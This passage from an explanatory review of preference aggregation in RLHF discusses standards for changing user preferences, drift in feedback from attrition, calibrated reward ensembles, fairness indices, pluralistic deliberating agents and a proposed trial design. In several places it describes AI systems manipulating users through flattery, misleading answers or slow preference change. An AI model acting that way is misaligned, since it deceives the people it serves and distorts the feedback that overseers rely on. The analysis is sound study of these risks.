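| Natural change | those the person would have had without the system | rules out improving on that course |
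| Constrained real-time | those at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | may leave the system little to do |
| Short-sighted | those at this moment, ignoring the future | still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | one set that someone declares correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | every set the person could come to have | often allows only inaction |

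Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is close to the final or short-sighted standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, their judgment already reflects that influence.

A system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. Planning further ahead lets it account for that loss, but also makes slow manipulation possible, because the system can then find it worthwhile to spend a long time changing someone's preferences.

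Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, unambiguous improvement, is the most cautious. It allows the system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard will often be too restrictive.

The examples are deliberately simple and show that each standard can fail, but not how often. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Most people would approve of that influence, so we can't tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable.

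One reply, from Carroll and colleagues, is that people manage to help one another without a complete theory of changing preferences. On this view, developers should aim for acceptable trade-offs, just as voters accept voting rules that can't be perfect. Another reply is to restrict how the system may influence people. A developer can forbid lies and flattery without deciding what Bob ought to believe. This seems the most practical reply, but it wouldn't settle whether the system should encourage Derek to become a poet, since that wouldn't require deceiving him.

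Sharma and colleagues instead consider influence harmful when it leads people away from their own deeper values. This standard explains the difference between Bob and the piano student, if the student already wanted to make music. But to apply it, a developer would need to know someone's deeper values, which most conversations don't reveal.

Developers could also ask people in advance what influence they would welcome. This respects people's choices, but earlier and later choices can conflict, and somebody then has to decide which to follow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

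Carroll and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to the values of a whole society. In the running example, suppose that each month, 2% of the people whose favourite answer the model doesn't give come to prefer the one it does give. If the developer chooses x, support for x over y rises from 55% to 65% within a year. If the developer chooses y, support for x falls to 43%, and y has the majority. Since most people would support the developer's choice in either case, later approval is poor evidence for the original decision unless the developer also asks people who didn't use the model.

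### Responsiveness or capture by the latest users

If a developer does not track changes in values, earlier raters stay in control, as in Freedman's example of values from 1956, but tracking changes too eagerly gives control to whoever is using the model now. Whether an update is responsive depends on who has changed and why.

Recent users are often the people who liked the previous version. Suppose the model always gives x, and 1,000 users start in the usual proportions. Each month, 2% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 leave. After six months about 487 members of group 1 and 239 of group 2 remain, so group 1 makes up 67% of the users. Nobody has changed their mind, but support for x over y has risen by 12 points. Even pooling, which originally selected y, would now select x. A developer who looked only at recent feedback would conclude that the model was getting better at giving people what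 they want. Either asking people why they left or continuing to count their earlier votes would correct this.

Very short cycles have a similar problem. Each version of Composer gets feedback only from programmers working during its cycle of a few hours. Older feedback still has some influence, because each new version starts from the last one. But unless Cursor balances the batches of feedback, its model may drift back and forth as different countries start their working day.

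Developers have a strong case for following a change in feedback when returning raters have changed their minds, people who didn't use the model have moved in the same direction, and the new view lasts. The case is weak when the change appears only among heavy users of the current model, or follows an update that made the model more agreeable. In cases between these, a developer could use a short window of feedback to detect possible changes and a longer one to decide whether to act on them.

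How quickly a developer should act on new feedback also depends on the subject. A model that follows a passing fashion for short answers does little harm, and the developer can soon reverse the change. If the model becomes more or less ready to agree with users' suspicions about their families, the effects are much harder to undo, because some users may already have acted on its answers. Before making that kind of change, a developer should wait for evidence from outside the feedback stream, even if this disappoints current users for a few months.

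## How aggregation schemes are assessed

A developer choosing between a rule that gives x and one that gives y may find that a proof supports the first and a survey supports the second, because proofs and surveys test different things. The developer therefore needs to know what each kind of test can show.

### Proofs and simulated raters

A mathematical guarantee, such as a limit on regret or distortion, covers every case that meets its assumptions, even untested ones. But it often describes the worst case, which may be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that following a randomly chosen rater can lose nearly all the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. They then calculated the loss on four datasets of real choices (about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers) and found that it was limited, because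 none of the datasets had that pattern.

Simulated raters let researchers change one thing at a time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a test in which 60 programmed raters, split into three equal groups, made 971 comparisons. One group preferred answers of 20–35 words, another preferred 60–90 words, and the third wanted technical answers of 40–60 words. This design separates the effects of aggregation from those of careless labelling, but it can't show that real people fall into these three groups, because the researchers created them.

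AI models can also stand in for raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label comparisons, because most datasets have too few raters per item to estimate how opinion is divided. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) uses 14 invented personas played by AI, and acknowledges that testing AI judges against AI labels can be circular. If the model playing a farmer and the model judging the answers share a mistaken idea of what farmers like, the judge will pass the test even though it is wrong.

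### Predicting the majority or the split

Another test is to hide some real judgments and see how well a method predicts them. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that match the majority label. In the running example, a reward model that always prefers x to y has perfect accuracy, although 45% of raters disagree with it.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different standard, pairwise calibration. The developer trains a set of reward models and gives each one a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first answer equals the share of the population that prefers it. In the running example, two models are enough. One has a weight of 0.55 and ranks the answers as group 1 does, and the other has a weight of 0.45 and ranks them as group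 2 does.

The calibration error is the average, over pairs of answers a and b, of

(weight of models preferring a to b − share of raters preferring a to b)²

A single model that always follows the majority has an error of (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025 on both x against y and x against z, and zero on y against z. Its average error is 0.135, while the two-model set has none.

A small set of reward models can be close to calibrated even in a large population. If the developer could pick k raters at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward model, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, that bound is 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP. They instead build the set in stages. The first model learns the vote shares, each later model learns to correct the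 remaining error, and the method recalculates the weights after each addition. It requires several votes on each comparison but not the raters' identities.

Halpern and colleagues tested this on three datasets of human votes and one of votes by AI reward models. On new prompts, sets of only two to four models often had clearly lower error than any single model that always picks a side could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models.

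That benchmark puts single models at a disadvantage by making them pick a side, when a Bradley–Terry model can also predict a probability. In the running example, the pooled fit has an average error of only about 0.03 when we use its predicted shares. Making it pick a side is fairer if the developer optimises strongly, since the policy will then nearly always give the answer with the higher score. Halpern and colleagues also did not train a separate policy on each reward model, but compared the reward models' preferences by having them rank sample answers.

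A calibrated set of models may not represent any real person. Suppose half the raters want short answers to two prompts and the other half want long answers to both. A set with one model that always prefers short answers and one that always prefers long answers is calibrated. The set is also calibrated if one model prefers a short answer on the first prompt and a long answer on the second, and the other model prefers the reverse, though no rater has either combination of preferences. Calibration is also the wrong goal for factual questions. If 30% of raters prefer an unsafe cooking time for chicken, a calibrated set gives that preference a weight of 30%.

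Raters' inconsistency limits how accurately any scheme can predict their choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests checking whether people give the same judgment twice. If raters repeat their choice 80% of the time and their errors are independent, even a perfect model of their preferences would predict only about 89% of their choices.

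Predictions can also be good on average but poor on contested items. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one Llama model's scores correlated at 0.43 with human scores over 500 items, but at only 0.25 on the 60% of items with the most disagreement. Some of this drop may be a statistical effect, because contested items probably have similar average scores, which tends to lower the correlation.

### Results by group

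Reporting results for each group shows who loses under a rule. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared training on the average, the lowest and the highest of the groups' rewards with a method that gives more weight to groups it has served poorly so far. They measured fairness with an index:

fairness = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' rewards / their mean)²)

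Their adaptive method scored about 0.99 on the index for two measures of reward, but the index measures only equality. Two groups with rewards of 0.3 each get a perfect score of 1, while groups with 0.9 and 0.6 get 0.96, although both are much better off. Researchers should therefore publish each group's reward alongside any such index. *APPA* reports more of this information for a similar method. The worst-served group did up to 28% better than under averaging, and overall results were better in most configurations than when training on the lowest group reward.

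The groups in Srewa and colleagues' test were countries, and they used small models to predict how people in each country would answer survey questions. The rewards measure how closely the language model matched those predictions, so they don't show that people in those countries would like its answers.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues used real raters and examined how models trained on their ratings behaved. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues then trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways: keeping every rating, taking the majority, using only unanimous ratings, using the first rater's rating, and averaging the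 ratings.

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking the majority did. This suggests that how a developer handles disagreement can strongly affect the model. However, some of the gain may come from having more data, since keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while majority voting leaves at most one label for each of 1,761 answers. Lower toxicity is also only part of what raters want, and they disagree about what is toxic. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

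Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules using the preferences of the same 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset. Pooling, following a random rater and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Limiting how badly anyone could do prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people. These results are calculations from estimated preferences, with 15 features describing each answer, so they don't show how a trained language model would behave.

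### Live tests

A/B tests like those at Cursor record what real users do. Because the company assigns versions at random, it can be fairly confident that a large difference in behaviour comes from the versions. But the total it compares also aggregates preferences. Suppose users keep only their favourite answer, and members of group 2 use the model twice as often as members of group 1. Then x is the favourite in only 38% of uses, although 55% of users prefer it. Counting each user once would correct this, and separate results for each group would show who gains from the change. The test would still miss anything that users do not notice while it runs, such as a hidden bug or bad advice.

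### Agents that deliberate for people

Researchers can also ask participants whether a process was fair. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, studied AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities on a subject such as AI and privacy:

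- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the policy alone.

Participants comparing the three rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred to take part themselves. According to Anthis and colleagues, pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness could be due to chance.

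The 68% figure matches the results of a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The agents recovered less than 60% of the gap when participants compared the three processes directly, and about 40% in ratings given during the process. The agents beat the single AI on every measure, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. None of the processes included other people, and participants split evenly when asked to choose between pluralistic agents and a discussion with other humans.

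Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which the agents represented simulated people, and measured how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their person's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than giving them accurately. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and those using Claude Opus 5 had more than those using any of four other models.

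A repeat of the experiment with Gemini models shows how large these effects are. A person's match with the final budget averaged 75.0 out of 100 in their own group and 68.8 in groups where nobody represented them, so being represented added about 6 points. Stating numbers added 2.5 points, going from 5 to 100 words per message added about 3.4, and going from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3.1. If these effects are additive, someone who uses all three tactics would score about 9 points higher than someone who does the opposite, which is more than the average gain from being represented at all.

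Satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reveal this problem. Participants with less cooperative agents were keener than average on pluralistic agents relative to direct discussion. Each person may be happy to have a forceful agent, but a fixed budget can't move towards everyone's wishes at once. People may also be easy to please. When the simulated people's agents wrote general policy statements instead of budgets, those people rated their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 and another group's policy 3.97.

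### Choosing which pairs raters see

Developers can also save raters' time by choosing comparisons carefully. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested ways of doing this on 100 simulated items, each with a hidden true value. It scored each method by how well its estimates correlated with the true values. The baseline chose pairs at random and fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

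Swiss InfoGain, the best method in its paper, adapts a tournament system from chess. After each round, it looks for pairs whose result is hard to predict, because a near-certain result provides little information. It ranks pairs by p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. This score is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the baseline needed more than 17,500 to do better. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe this as greater data efficiency, with about 86% fewer comparisons. With budgets above about 15,000 comparisons, pairing every item with every other and counting wins worked best. Swiss InfoGain needs each round's results before it can choose the next round's comparisons, which is not a major problem when feedback already arrives in batches.

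The simulation assumes that each item has one true value, so all disagreement is error. When raters have different values, choosing which pairs to compare based on how uncertain the results are could change the winner. In the running example, pooling picks y only because y always beats z. A method that stopped asking raters to compare y and z because the result was never in doubt would put x first.

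### The running example under five rules

The table applies criteria from earlier sections to 20 similar prompts in the running example. For bridging, each rater approves their top two answers. The proportional rule is sequential Phragmén, and each rater approves only their first choice. Accuracy weighting uses the majority's preference as the right answer, and the table shows its result after many rounds.

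| | Pooling | Majority comparison | Accuracy weighting | Bridging | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | y 20 times | x 20 times | x 20 times | y 20 times | x 11 times, y 9 times |
| Always gives the Condorcet winner | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Has the highest average value, if raters' choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Never gives a group its last choice | yes | no | no | yes | no |
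| Gives each group its first choice in proportion to its size | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Group 1 gains nothing by claiming to prefer z to y | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives every rater equal influence | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Gives more influence to raters who are often right about checkable facts | no | no | yes | no | no |

No rule could pass every row, because a model that always gives x can't also give group 2 its first choice nine times in 20. The rule that passes the most rows isn't necessarily the best, because some criteria matter more than others, depending on the subject.

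Several entries also depend on assumptions about the raters. If raters approve of their top two answers, the proportional rule gives y every time and has the same results as bridging on the first four criteria. If group 1 values y at only 0.1, x has the highest average value, so majority comparison and accuracy weighting pass the average-value criterion, while pooling and bridging fail it.

### A fair comparison

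A fair test would apply all five rules to feedback from the same real people over several months. It could work as follows.

1. **Recruit a lasting panel.** The researchers give each rater an anonymous code, so that they can link that person's judgments. They also repeat some comparisons to measure how consistent each rater is.
2. **Train one copy of the same model under each rule.** Every week, each rater judges equal numbers of answers from all five copies without knowing which is which. They choose the better answer in each pair and say whether each answer is acceptable, since some rules need approvals. Each copy learns only from feedback on its own answers, and all five have the same limit on how far they can move from the starting model.
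3. **Change the panel on dates fixed in advance.** For example, the researchers could randomly remove 25 of every 55 raters in group 1, which lowers its share from 55% to 40%, and bring them back two months later. The change in the panel doesn't mean that anybody has changed their mind, so a rule meant to serve the original population should barely react.
4. **Judge the trained models.** New people from the target population, who have never been on the panel, rate the models' answers to new prompts. The researchers report the results for each group and score checkable facts separately.

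To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in approval between two models, the researchers would need about 1,600 independent judgments per model in each group. With five models and two groups, that comes to 16,000 per round of testing, which seems feasible given that Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons. They should also train each model more than once, because two runs under the same rule can produce different models.

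The researchers would have to choose the target population and the main criteria before the trial starts. Otherwise, supporters of each rule could cite whichever result favours it. They should also group some raters by their answers to a separate set of questions, since grouping them by age or nationality may not capture the divisions that matter.

Because the panel sees answers from all five copies, this design can't show whether any one copy changes its users' preferences. To test that, the researchers would need to randomly assign other people to one copy each and retest them on fixed answer pairs, as in the previous section.
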